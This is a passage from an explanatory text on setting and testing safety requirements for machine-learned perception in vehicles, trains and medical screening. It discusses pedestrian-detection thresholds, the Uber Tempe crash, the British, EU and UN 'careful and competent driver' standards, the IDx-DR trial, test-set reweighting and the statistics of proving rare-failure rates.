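A limit of 7 per cent also depends on having a driver. Borg and colleagues rate a missed pedestrian as highly controllable because the driver can still brake, whereas a driver can do nothing about a car that brakes for no reason. A team building the driverless delivery van from the earlier examples therefore could not use the same limit.

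With the missing parts filled in, the requirement for the van might read as follows. By day, within the conditions in the domain table, the detector shall report every person in or within 2 metres of the van's path by the time the van is 16 metres from them, with a box overlap of at least 0.5. This applies to people who are standing, seated, partly hidden or pushing something. Tests shall show with 95 per cent confidence that the detector misses no more than 1 in 100 encounters in each of these groups.

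If the detector misses nobody, the team needs 299 independent encounters per group, because a detector that missed exactly 1 per cent would have no misses in 299 encounters slightly less than 5 per cent of the time. SMIRK's requirements include no confidence level. Its roughly 200,000 test images would not count as 200,000 independent encounters, because they show only three figures, often in nearly identical frames. The van's longer requirement still leaves out people who fit none of the groups, and the figure of 1 in 100 has to come from a decision about the overall risk.

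### Requirements based on human eyesight

Developers can set limits for snow or blur by measuring how much people can cope with, rather than by judgement. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, propose that a change to an image should not affect a model's answer if it does not affect a person's. They tested this on car recognition with eight kinds of change, including frost, blur, noise, brightness and contrast.

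The requirements first needed a common scale for visual change, because "frost level 3" and "blur level 3" are not comparable. The scale uses visual information fidelity (VIF), an existing measure of image quality that falls below 1 as an image loses information a viewer could use. The visual change is 1 − VIF, or zero if people cannot see the change or if it improves the image.

About 2,000 people then took part online. Each image appeared for 0.2 seconds, and participants said whether it contained a car. For each kind of change, five people judged each of 1,000 altered images, and others judged the originals. The researchers sorted the answers by visual change and looked for the point at which people did significantly worse. That point was 0.84 for frost, 0.98 for defocus blur, and only 0.48 for random colour changes.

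Up to that point, the model has to be at least as accurate on altered images as on the originals. A second requirement, consistency, is that the model give the same answer before and after the change. Testing it requires no labels, so the team does not have to settle what counts as a car or a pedestrian. But a model that misses a wheelchair user in a clear image can meet this requirement by missing the same person in frost. The accuracy requirement also compares the model only with itself. In one of the researchers' worked examples, a model that is correct on a third of the images passes because it is still correct on a third after the change. Each requirement therefore needs a separate limit on misses in clear images.

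None of the 13 models that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95 per cent confidence, but this sounds worse than it is. A model passes only if its estimated drop in accuracy plus 1.645 standard deviations is zero or less. With added noise, the widely used ResNet50 fell from 99.53 to 99.08 per cent, a drop of 0.45 percentage points with a standard deviation of 0.61. With that standard deviation, even a model with no drop would have failed. To pass, ResNet50 would have had to score a full percentage point higher on noisy images than on clear ones, which was impossible because it was already within half a point of 100 per cent. A usable requirement would allow a small stated drop and specify a larger sample.

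Other failures were substantial. One model's accuracy on a set of small, low-resolution images fell from 99.4 to 91.3 per cent under changes in contrast that people tolerated. Hu and colleagues also found that common benchmarks cover the range of human tolerance unevenly, so a model could rank higher on a benchmark than in their tests.

In *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (2024), Shen, Hu and colleagues later extended the tests to 14 kinds of change and to the full range from an intact image to one with nothing left to see. They found a larger gap between people and neural networks than earlier tests had shown. Some kinds of change had similar effects on people, which could make future experiments cheaper.

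The thresholds do not carry over to a pedestrian detector. The limit for frost was 0.84 on ordinary photographs but 0.61 on the low-resolution set, so a team would have to repeat the experiment with pedestrians and images from its own camera. A driver also has longer to look than the 0.2 seconds allowed in the experiment. Where people see badly, as on an unlit road, a machine could meet the requirement while detecting pedestrians poorly, even if its radar or thermal camera could do better.

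### The missing situation in Tempe

A car whose detector meets an exact range requirement can still kill someone if the developers left out a situation they could have foreseen. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) described such a case in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), its report on the Uber crash in Tempe. Elaine Herzberg was pushing her bicycle across Mill Avenue just before ten in the evening. The road was dry and lit by street lights, according to the NTSB.

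According to Smart Cities Dive's summary of the findings, the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its developers had not programmed it to react to people crossing outside a crosswalk. *Blind Spot*, another account of the investigation, explains that the system restarted its tracking each time its label for her changed, so it did not recognise that she was moving into the car's path. With 1.5 seconds left, it planned to steer around what it had classified as a stationary obstacle. It then identified a moving bicycle on a collision course and dropped that plan.

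At about 64 km/h, a car travels roughly 100 metres in 5.6 seconds. With the delivery van's brakes, it needs about 25 metres to stop on a dry road. The Uber vehicle would easily have met a requirement to detect obstacles at 25 metres. Even 1.2 seconds before the impact, when the system recognised the emergency, full braking with the van's values would have reduced the speed to about 28 km/h. But Uber had disabled emergency braking because it behaved erratically, so the car only began to slow gradually.

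It was foreseeable that people would cross at that spot. Streetsblog USA reports that pedestrians had crossed there before and that the nearest crosswalk was 360 feet (110 metres) away, so using the crosswalk could have meant a detour of about 220 metres. The first AMLAS requirement covers pedestrians on or close to a crossing, so it too would have left Herzberg out if a team had applied it unchanged to this road.

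Two more requirements would have addressed the problem directly. The system should assume that a person near the road may cross anywhere, and it should keep an object's recorded movement when it changes the object's label. The second is a partial specification of the kind Salay and Czarnecki describe. A tester can check it without deciding whether a woman pushing a bicycle is a pedestrian or a cyclist.

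Some of the failures were not in the software. The safety driver was watching a video, and Uber's test unit had no formal safety plan, as Fortune (2019) reported. Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. That is Uber's own assessment, but it is consistent with the original system having first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact.

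### Requirements drafted by foundation models

Writing such requirements is laborious, and several research groups now use foundation models, large general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots, to produce drafts. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) sets out a research agenda for this. The model takes regulations, design documents or accident reports as input and generates requirements in a restricted formal language. Separate tools check each draft and return any errors to the model, which revises the draft. Zheng and colleagues want engineers to treat every draft as a candidate and to record its source, its assumptions and how far it has been checked.

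An existing system called TARGET turns traffic regulations into formal descriptions and then into simulated driving tests. Another, SAFE, uses accident reports, including road sketches, to reconstruct crashes in simulation. The choice of source strongly affects which dangers the requirements cover. A model given only traffic rules may write a requirement in which pedestrians cross at crosswalks, which would repeat Uber's omission of people who cross elsewhere. Accident reports include many such people, but they contain little information about dangers that have not yet caused a crash.

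Software can check a draft for correct syntax, contradictions and agreement with recorded behaviour. Suppose one draft requires the van to stop from 40 km/h within 16 metres and another limits its braking to 3 m/s² to protect the cargo. Stopping in time takes about 4.9 m/s², so a solver, a program that looks for values that satisfy all the requirements at once, will find none. But if a draft defines a pedestrian as an upright person, the solver will find no contradiction. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that a specification can be internally consistent and still fail to capture what people intended.

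People therefore have to check the meaning. Zheng and colleagues include human review but don't say who should do it. For the van, the reviewers should include a safety engineer, who can trace each requirement to a hazard, and people who know the site, such as its manager and a wheelchair user who works there. They will find more problems by judging concrete cases than by reading formulas. The team could show them images of a road worker kneeling, a child on a scooter and a woman pushing a bicycle, and ask whether the van must brake for each. If their answer differs from what the draft implies, the draft needs changing. A second foundation model could suggest further cases, but it may have learned from much the same texts and overlook the same people.

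Drafts that are quick to produce also increase the amount of reviewing. If a model produces 600 requirements overnight and each takes ten minutes to review, one person needs 100 hours to review them all. If the team skips this review, the original phrase's vagueness remains in formal statements that fewer people can read.

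## Setting acceptance criteria

An acceptance criterion is the measure and threshold used to decide whether a system is safe enough to release, such as the delivery van's limit of 1 missed encounter in 100. As the earlier pedestrian example showed, the same system can pass or fail depending on how a vague word in the specification is interpreted. The result can also depend on the mix of test cases if the specification doesn't define that mix.

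### One classifier and three accuracies

Wiesbrock gives the example of a network that sorts pictures into cats and dogs. Its maker promises a customer that the network will be right 90 per cent of the time in Germany. It recognises 95 per cent of cats but only 85 per cent of dogs. The customer hires two testers, who each pick 1,000 pictures.

| Test pictures | Dogs | Cats | Accuracy | Promise of 90% |
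|---|---|---|---|---|
| First tester | 100 | 900 | 94% | Kept |
| Second tester | 900 | 100 | 86% | Broken |
| German proportions | 429 | 571 | 90.7% | Kept |

The testers counted correctly, but their pictures did not match the German ratio of about three dogs to four cats. Both would have got 90.7 per cent if they had measured accuracy on dogs and cats separately and weighted the two figures by that ratio. The network achieves its promised accuracy wherever at least half the pictures show cats.

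Even "in Germany" is too vague. The promise has to specify where the pictures come from, because the ratio of dogs to cats in them may differ from the ratio in the country. For example, pictures from a camera in a park might show four dogs for every cat, and the same network would be right on only 87 per cent of them.

Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, states the criterion in a general form. A stands for the assumptions about the operating domain, G for the guarantee that the output must meet, and AC for the lowest acceptable probability:

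P(input satisfies A and output satisfies G) ÷ P(input satisfies A) ≥ AC

For the classifier, A means the picture shows a cat or dog in Germany, G means the answer is right, and AC is 0.9. Each input counts in proportion to how often it occurs in operation. Nobody fully knows these frequencies in an open context, so Burton treats any measured failure rate as an approximation. Dividing the number of failures by the number of tests gives every tested input the same weight, which is safe only if the test set contains inputs in the proportions expected in operation.

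### An average that hides a group

Wiesbrock's other example is a system that is allowed to miss a person on railway tracks in at most 1 in 100 million cases. It misses people with light skin in 1 in 10 billion cases and people with dark skin in 2 in 100 million. If both groups are equally common, the average is 1.005 in 100 million. Wiesbrock rounds this down and treats the requirement as met, although the average is slightly over the limit. If 60 per cent of people were light-skinned, the average would be about 0.81 in 100 million and the system would pass without rounding. It would still miss dark-skinned people at twice the permitted rate and 200 times as often as light-skinned people.

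Wiesbrock therefore applies the limit to each group separately, citing the German constitution's ban on discrimination. The criterion must then name the groups. Six characteristics, such as skin colour, height and clothing, produce 729 combinations if each has three values, and no team could demonstrate a rate of 1 in 100 million for each of them. The team therefore has to select groups that the law protects or that the detector is likely to miss, such as road workers in SMIRK's case.

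### Four principles for the threshold

| Principle | What somebody has to define | Who favours it |
|---|---|---|
| No worse than existing systems | The system to compare with, and whether gains for some people may offset losses for others | French railways and, for automated vehicles, the EU |
| As low as reasonably practicable | The available safety measures, their cost and the value of avoiding harm | British health and safety law |
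| Better than human drivers | Which drivers, on which roads and in what conditions | Many respondents to British consultations |
| An absolute rate | The harm, the unit of exposure and each component's share | Aviation regulators |

The choice of criterion can decide whether a system passes. Suppose human-driven vans in the business park injure 2.0 people per million kilometres, the careful and sober drivers among them injure 1.3, and the driverless van injures 1.6. The driverless van would pass if it had to be no worse than the existing vans or better than the average driver, but it would fail if it had to match the careful and sober drivers or meet an absolute limit of 1.0.

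Whether the system's risk is as low as reasonably practicable depends on what further precautions the company could take. Suppose thermal cameras would reduce injuries from 1.6 to 1.2 per million kilometres. For a fleet that drives a million kilometres a year, that prevents 0.4 injuries a year. If the cameras cost £50,000 a year, each prevented injury costs £125,000. Under *Edwards v National Coal Board* (Court of Appeal, 1949), an employer can reject a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. If the company values preventing an average injury at £60,000, the cost is about twice the benefit, and it is debatable whether that is grossly disproportionate.

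French railways call the first principle GAMAB, short for "globally at least as good". Accident records can supply the threshold, but the principle allows a new system to be as dangerous as the old one, and a pavement delivery robot may have no obvious predecessor. The practicability principle requires continued improvement. This is hard to apply to learned systems because a team can nearly always collect more data and retrain, so the team cannot tell when to stop until someone has put a value on the harm.

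An absolute rate is the easiest criterion to compare between makers. Aviation authorities expect catastrophic failures of a large aeroplane's systems to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. But the unit affects how strict a rate is. A limit of one death per 10 million hours allows five deaths per billion kilometres for a shuttle averaging 20 km/h, but only one for a motorway car averaging 100 km/h.

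### Careful and competent drivers in Britain

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act received Royal Assent on 20 May 2024, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. It requires a statement of safety principles, which ministers must consider when they decide whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The statement must aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and for safer roads than Britain would otherwise have. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) contains the draft, which was published in June, and the consultation closed on 9 September.

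British courts already judge human drivers against the standard of a competent and careful driver. Under the Road Traffic Act 1988, driving below that standard is careless, and driving far below it is dangerous.

The Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform, had consulted on three possible standards for automated vehicles:

- as safe as a competent and careful human driver
- as safe as a human driver who does not cause a fault accident
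- safer overall than the average human driver

Every respondent wanted automated vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed on other points. When an earlier government proposed the first standard, 56 per cent of respondents supported it and 39 per cent opposed it. Some wanted a more demanding standard, while others doubted that the vehicles could meet the proposed one.

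The draft sets the minimum at the level of careful and competent drivers. The Department argues that this is already stricter than the average across all drivers, which includes drunk and distracted ones. It adds that nobody has defined a higher standard, and that a standard stricter than international rules could delay vehicles that would save lives.

Most of the available evidence concerns the weaker comparison, with an average driver. The Department cites research by Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, covering 56.7 million miles. It found 85 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes and 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The Department concludes that current vehicles, on average, outperform an average driver, but cautions that the findings come from one operator. Comparing the vehicles with careful drivers would require knowing how far people drive while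 sober and attentive, and how often they crash when they do.

The draft describes behaviour instead of setting a numerical threshold. Its ten principles include obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards, adapting to the weather and staying within the vehicle's design limits. The British driving-test agency has adapted its examiners' assessment framework for automated vehicles. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more specific approach, which would compare automated vehicles with a driver good enough to enter the national training programme for driving examiners.

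Examiners can observe such behaviour before release. The Department assumes that vehicles which behave like careful and competent drivers will collectively be as safe as those drivers, but the consultation offers no evidence for this. A van could signal, give way and brake smoothly throughout an examination and still fail to detect one e-scooter rider in fifty.

Two of the principles help with the problems in Wiesbrock's examples. One is that developers should avoid a disproportionate increase in risk for any group of road users, though it sets no threshold for "disproportionate". The other requires comparisons with human drivers to use similar places and circumstances, and to use drivers who are unimpaired, attentive and law-abiding.

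### Unreasonable risk in EU and UN rules

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines unreasonable risk as an overall level of risk for occupants and other road users that is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations within the operating domain.

The word "overall" allows a gain for one group to offset a loss for another. Suppose that, over some distance, manually driven vehicles kill six occupants and four pedestrians, while automated ones kill three occupants and six pedestrians. Total deaths fall from ten to nine, so the risk is reasonable under the definition, although pedestrian deaths rise by half. Another provision forbids ranking the protection of people outside the vehicle below that of its occupants, but it covers emergency manoeuvres and does not limit the number of pedestrian deaths.

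The manufacturer sets the acceptance criteria, taking into account accident data, the performance of carefully driven vehicles and the state of the art. These can lead to different thresholds, as they did for the van (2.0 and 1.3 injuries per million kilometres). A footnote gives one death per 10 million hours of operation as an indicative figure, and allows manufacturers to use other measures if they can justify them.

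The rules for automated valet parking are much tighter. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) limits the speed to 30 km/h and requires the car to avoid every collision with people or obstacles in its forward path. The approval authority, not the manufacturer, sets the pass and fail criteria. A car park's low speeds and restricted layout make such a strict rule feasible.

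Even this rule has a loosely defined term, the "smallest relevant object", which several tests place in front of the car, for instance behind a curve or at the bottom of a ramp. The regulation defines it as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to, and the manufacturer specifies it. A system that cannot detect a crawling toddler could therefore be tested with a larger dummy. The ban on collisions would still cover the toddler, and the authority can demand additional scenarios, so it should ask how the manufacturer chose the object.

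Draft UN Regulation No. 185 combines the British and EU terms. A system must be free from unreasonable safety risk and perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the text on 30 July. It will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the parties to the underlying treaty object. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) expects the EU to incorporate the regulation into its own approval rules.

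The regulation relies more on safety management, a safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail criteria, according to a session report in UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*. The group was still discussing definitions in May, when an expert proposed counting animals as road users. Others asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects, and the group postponed the question.

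Guidance on the open terms is also unfinished. A proposal summarised by GlobalAutoRegs would have manufacturers explain how they apply the idea of a competent and careful driver. They could compare the system with a reference driver, assess its behaviour or combine the two, and the guidance would not favour any approach. *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a proposal from the engineering association SAE, would count a performance problem as an unreasonable risk only if its frequency and severity present an unreasonable risk within the operating domain. This definition is circular, although it does identify frequency and severity as the factors an assessor should examine.

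UN Regulation No. 157, an earlier rule for automated lane keeping, shows that the phrase can be made precise for a single manoeuvre. Its model of a careful driver takes 0.75 seconds to start braking after recognising that another car is cutting in, then brakes at up to 0.774 g. Developers can simulate this driver and check whether their system avoids the same collisions. If the delay were one second, some collisions that now count as avoidable would count as unavoidable.

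### Whether the law should leave its terms open

A numerical limit would be hard to check when a regulator most needs it. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a system causes no more than one death per 10 million hours takes about 30 million hours of operation without a death. A thousand vehicles running ten hours a day would need more than eight years to complete those hours. The Department for Transport rejected a numerical target partly because early British deployments will be too small and collision statistics arrive after the decision to authorise a vehicle.

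Open terms can also cover conduct that no one thought to measure. A car that drives into wet concrete may injure nobody and so stay within an injury limit, but a careful driver would have stopped. A standard that refers to the state of the art also becomes stricter as technology improves, without a new law.

However, the comparison with human drivers offers limited reassurance. A court can examine what happened before deciding whether one driver was "careful and competent", but a regulator has to apply the standard in advance to thousands of vehicles in situations that nobody has listed. Participants in the Department's public workshops also found the phrase somewhat ambiguous.

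Manufacturers have an interest in choosing a lenient comparison. The UN treaty provides for countries to recognise each other's approvals, so one authority's generous interpretation could allow vehicles onto roads in other countries.

Open terms in the law are defensible if the criterion for each product is fixed in advance. Before testing, the manufacturer should state the comparison drivers, the roads, the unit of risk, the groups and the threshold, and the authority should be able to reject them. Otherwise, a manufacturer whose van injures 1.6 people per million kilometres can choose the average driver as the comparison after seeing the results.

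### The IDx-DR trial

Medical trials commonly fix their criteria in advance. IDx-DR is a learned system that examines photographs of both eyes for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. It advises either a visit to an eye specialist or another test in 12 months. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports a test of the system on patients at ten American primary care sites. Abràmoff founded the company that makes IDx-DR.

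The trial defined disease as level 35 or higher on an established severity scale, or swelling in the central retina, in at least one eye. A specialist reading centre judged this from more detailed images. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the system flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the system clears.

| Measure | Threshold set in advance | Result | 95% confidence interval |
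|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8–91.2% |
| Specificity | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3–92.7% |

Separate thresholds avoid the problem with the cats and dogs, because adding healthy patients cannot make up for missed disease. The system missed 25 of the 198 people with the disease. The sensitivity result is less decisive than it looks, because its confidence interval extends below 85 per cent. The statistical test only had to rule out a sensitivity below 75 per cent and a specificity below 77.5 per cent. Abràmoff and colleagues cite studies in which eye specialists, judged against the same severity scale, found only 33 to 73 per cent of cases.

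The trial enrolled 900 people, but the main analysis covers 819. The other 81 either did not finish the procedure or lacked a usable result from the reading centre or IDx-DR. The trial also excluded people who already had a diagnosis of retinopathy, persistent vision problems or earlier retinal treatment. The US Food and Drug Administration authorised the system in April 2018 for a similarly narrow use. These exclusions are reasonable in a clinic, which can send such patients straight to a specialist, but a self-driving car has to deal with the difficult pedestrians it meets.

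Whether a system meets an acceptance criterion can depend on how disease is defined. *Validation of automated screening for referable diabetic retinopathy with the IDx-DR device in the Hoorn Diabetes Care System* (Van der Heijden, Abràmoff and colleagues, 2018) compared IDx-DR with three specialists in a Dutch diabetes care programme. Only 898 of 1,415 people had images good enough for both the specialists and the system. On one grading scale, 22 of the 898 needed referral and the system's sensitivity was 91 per cent. On another, 73 needed referral and sensitivity was 68 per cent. With the same photographs, the same system would have met a sensitivity threshold of 85 per cent on the first scale and missed it on the second.

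The disease was also much rarer in the Dutch programme than in the American trial. About 73 per cent of the people the system flagged in the American trial had the disease, compared with 12 per cent in the Dutch programme on the first scale. A clinic that expected the American figure would send far more healthy people to specialists than it had planned.

Later use also showed that the system can increase screening, which accuracy thresholds do not measure. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of 164 young people with diabetes. Everyone offered the automated test at their diabetes clinic completed an eye examination within six months, compared with 22 per cent of those referred to an eye specialist as usual. Many participants were younger than the age for which the FDA had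 authorised the system, so the trial provides little evidence of its accuracy in adults.

Attendance affects what "no worse than existing systems" should mean. If 100 people have the disease, and the American sensitivity and these attendance figures both apply, IDx-DR would find about 87 of them, while a perfect specialist whom only 22 per cent of patients visit would find 22. IDx-DR would therefore fail if compared with the perfect specialist's examination but easily pass if compared with the care that patients actually receive.

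## Testing across the defined domain

IDx-DR's developers could test their system on patients at ten clinics, but a team testing obstacle detection for a driverless train has to assemble its own test cases, because people rarely stand on railway tracks. Clause 9.3.3 of TR 5469 contains four questions for judging such a test set. The examples in the table are illustrative.

| Question | Example for the train |
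|---|---|
| Does every hazard in the hazard analysis have test data? | People on the track, cars on level crossings, fallen trees |
| Do the data cover the reasonable variations of each hazard? | People standing, walking and lying down, by day, at night and in fog |
| Are there enough data for each situation, and are they diverse enough? | Thousands of separate encounters, not thousands of frames from a few |
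| Do the results stay the same under variations that a person would consider unimportant? | The same answer when the coat is blue instead of green |

As with the braking team that forgot about ice, a test set without landslides will pass if nobody listed landslides as a hazard.

A detector can also look reliable because it has memorised its test cases. If a team films one bend for an afternoon and splits the frames at random between training and testing, almost every test frame will have a near-duplicate in the training data. TR 5469 therefore recommends keeping the two sets independent, if necessary by having another team or organisation do the testing. When labelled images are scarce, testers can run two detectors on the same images and examine where they disagree, but detectors trained on the same data will probably make the same mistakes on cases the data lacks.

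### Coverage and representativeness

A test set has good coverage if it contains every relevant kind of situation. It is representative if those situations occur in the same proportions as in operation. Testers need coverage to find weaknesses and representativeness to estimate how often the system will fail. A random sample of 10,000 train journeys could be representative but still lack coverage, because it might not include anyone lying between the rails.

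Combinatorial testing is a common way to achieve coverage. Engineers choose as few tests as possible while ensuring that every value of every condition, or every pair of values, occurs. TR 5469 suggests this method for checking whether test data lean towards particular situations. But combinatorial testing gives rare and common combinations about the same number of tests, so the resulting failure rate can be misleading.

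In the invented example below, testers ran 1,000 encounters with a person on the track in each of four conditions.

| Condition | People missed in 1,000 tests | Share of encounters on an ordinary line | Share on a night freight line in a foggy valley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 1 | 60% | 5% |
| Clear night | 5 | 35% | 30% |
| Foggy day | 20 | 2% | 5% |
| Foggy night | 100 | 3% | 60% |

The detector missed 126 people in 4,000 tests, or 3.2 per cent. It would miss 0.58 per cent on the ordinary line and 6.3 per cent on the line in the valley. The tests revealed the weakness in fog, which a small representative sample from the ordinary line might not have done. But their overall miss rate is wrong for both lines, for the same reason that the two testers of the cat and dog classifier disagreed.

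### A probabilistic model of a railway

Getting the proportions right requires estimating how often each combination of conditions occurs. Wiesbrock describes how to do this for automatic trains without entering a probability for every combination by hand.

The developer first divides the operating domain into classes. Tracks have a type, such as urban or high-speed, and consist of three to seven sections, each with a class of length and curvature. Weather, signals, road crossings and stations are also divided into classes. Combining one choice for each feature gives an abstract test case, for example a regional line with five sections, the first short and curving left, in light rain.

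The developer then assigns probabilities to each attribute, ignoring the others for the moment. A weather service can supply the frequency of snow, and a railway institute can supply the mix of line types.

Relations between attributes come last. Suppose it snows in 5 per cent of hours and is cold in 20 per cent. If software chose snow and temperature independently, 80 per cent of the snowy test cases would have warm weather. The developer adds the rule that snow requires cold, and the software finds a joint distribution that obeys it:

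| | Snow | No snow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 5% | 15% | 20% |
| Warm | 0% | 80% | 80% |
| Total | 5% | 95% | 100% |

The totals are unchanged, so the weather service's figures still hold.

Looser relations work similarly. The developer might draw a curve showing how temperature usually changes during the day. The software then looks for the joint distribution that stays as close as possible to the curve while keeping the separate frequencies of times and temperatures. This is an optimal transport problem. A noise setting, β, allows exceptions. Before the software adjusts the totals, a class i steps away from the expected one gets a relative weight of exp(−β × i²). With β = 1, a class one step away gets 37 per cent of the weight of the expected class, and with β = 0.1 it gets 90 per cent.

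The software uses these inputs to compute a Bayesian network, a set of linked conditional probabilities, and draws test cases from it. It then replaces each class with a concrete value, and a simulator can turn the result into images. A research project called AI-LOK tried this with a rudimentary railway model, in work that Wiesbrock calls exploratory. The only moving objects in the published example are a train and cars, and the cars do not slow down as they approach a crossing. A real test of level crossings would need to include this slowing, since it affects how often a car is on the track when a train arrives.

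### Reweighting old results

The same model can correct results from a test set with the wrong proportions. Testers assign each old case to a class and give it this weight:

weight = share of the class in operation ÷ share of the class in the test set

In the fog example, each condition made up 25 per cent of the tests, so for the ordinary line a clear day has a weight of 60 ÷ 25, or 2.4, and a foggy night has a weight of 3 ÷ 25, or 0.12. With these weights, the 126 misses count as 23, which gives the correct rate of 0.58 per cent.

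Reweighting also changes how certain the result is. One more miss on a clear day would raise the estimate as much as 20 more misses on foggy nights, yet the clear-day rate is based on a single miss. The team should therefore run more tests on clear days, even though the detector does best on them. If the old set contains no foggy nights, reweighting cannot make up for their absence. Wiesbrock notes that adding labels to old cases is easier than producing a new representative set, but that testers have to recalculate the statistical significance.

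The method relies on a uniformity assumption, that the failure rate is about the same for all cases within a class. Suppose half the people in the foggy-night tests wore reflective vests and half wore dark coats, and the detector missed 2 per cent of the first group and 18 per cent of the second. The average is the 10 per cent in the table. If nine out of ten people on the real track wear dark coats, the true rate for foggy nights is 16.4 per cent, and the overall rate rises from 0.58 to 0.77 per cent. The original estimate was too low because the foggy-night class was too broad, even though the class weights were correct.

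If the test cases in each class are a random sample from operation, they give the right average failure rate even when the rate varies within the class. The assumption of a uniform rate matters when the cases come from elsewhere, or when software picks values evenly within a range. One of Wiesbrock's examples is a class of "fast" speeds from 50 to 150 km/h. With a deceleration of 0.8 m/s², a train needs about 120 metres to stop from 50 km/h and almost 1,100 from 150 km/h, so an obstacle detector is unlikely to fail equally often throughout that class.

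Wiesbrock concedes that developers can hardly refine a model until every class is uniform, but argues that an approximate model is better than none. In earlier experiments, even rough statistical models did significantly better than combinatorial selection. This supports using such a model, but when safety limits are strict, errors in the model may matter more than the number of tests. If foggy nights make up 6 per cent of encounters instead of 3, with correspondingly fewer clear days, the miss rate in the example is 0.87 per cent instead of 0.58. Running a million more tests would not correct this error. An assessor should ask for the result under several plausible sets of probabilities, as well as a confidence interval.

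### How many test cases are enough

Suppose the detector may fail in at most 1 in 10,000 cases, and its developers believe that the true rate is half that. Let p₀ be the limit and p the expected rate. The test can go wrong by rejecting a detector that is as good as expected, with probability α, or by accepting one that fails at the limit, with probability β. (This β has nothing to do with the noise setting.) Wiesbrock gives the required number of independent, representative cases as:

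n ≥ (z₁₋α × √(p(1 − p)) + z₁₋β × √(p₀(1 − p₀)))² ÷ (p − p₀)²

The z values come from the normal distribution, where z is 1.645 for an error probability of 5 per cent. With p = 0.00005 and p₀ = 0.0001, the square roots are about 0.00707 and 0.01. Their sum times 1.645 is 0.0281. Squaring this and dividing by 0.00005² gives about 315,000 cases. The detector passes the test if it fails in no more than about 22 of these cases. It would fail in about 32 at the permitted rate and about 16 at the expected rate.

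A test that allows no failures, like the one with 299 encounters for the van's detector, is much shorter. The number of cases needed for 95 per cent confidence is roughly three divided by the limit, so a limit of 1 in 10,000 requires about 30,000 cases.

But good detectors often fail the short test. A detector that fails at half the permitted rate would average 1.5 failures in 30,000 cases and would have only a 22 per cent chance of getting through without any. The team may then be tempted to make a small change and try again with new cases. If a detector's failure rate is exactly at the limit and the changes don't improve it, it has about an even chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts. The assessor therefore needs to know about every attempt, including the failed ones.

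### Testing for rare harm

For the limit of 1 missed person in 100 million from the earlier railway example, the short test would need 300 million cases. Butler and Finelli (1993) made the general argument at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered software with a one-in-a-billion probability of failure during a ten-hour mission, or one failure in about 10 billion hours. The table shows the average time testers would have to wait for a single failure.

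| Copies running at once | Expected wait |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Engineers could instead record how reliability improves as they remove bugs, then extrapolate. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. One program's failure probability fell from 0.98 per input after the first bug was removed to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the team would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. The prospects are worse for a learned system, because retraining can introduce new failures while removing old ones.

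Testing takes less time for systems that make few decisions. A flight controller may process ten inputs per second, but software that makes one decision a day could complete the equivalent test in about 1.3 years if each case took a tenth of a second. The test would still need more than 400 million cases, and for a medical classifier somebody would have to establish the right diagnosis for each one.

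Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied similar statistics to cars. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. An automated fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to drive that far. If deaths occur, measuring a death rate close to the human one to within 20 per cent takes 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are much more common, at 77 per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough to show that the fleet's injury rate is no higher.

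Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers cannot prove a car is safe by test driving it before release. Google's test fleet had covered only about 1.3 million miles by 2015. Companies can now achieve the distances needed, but only because they put driverless taxis into public service first.

### The driverless crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company compares its crashes per million miles with those of human drivers on surface streets in the same areas, counting crashes regardless of who was at fault.

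| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |

This is strong evidence about injuries but much weaker evidence about deaths. Waymo gives no separate figure for fatal crashes because it considers the distance too short for a significant result. The total is almost exactly the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated a fleet would need to drive if it had no deaths. With one death, the requirement rises to about 435 million. Their benchmark also includes motorways, which Waymo's comparison leaves out.

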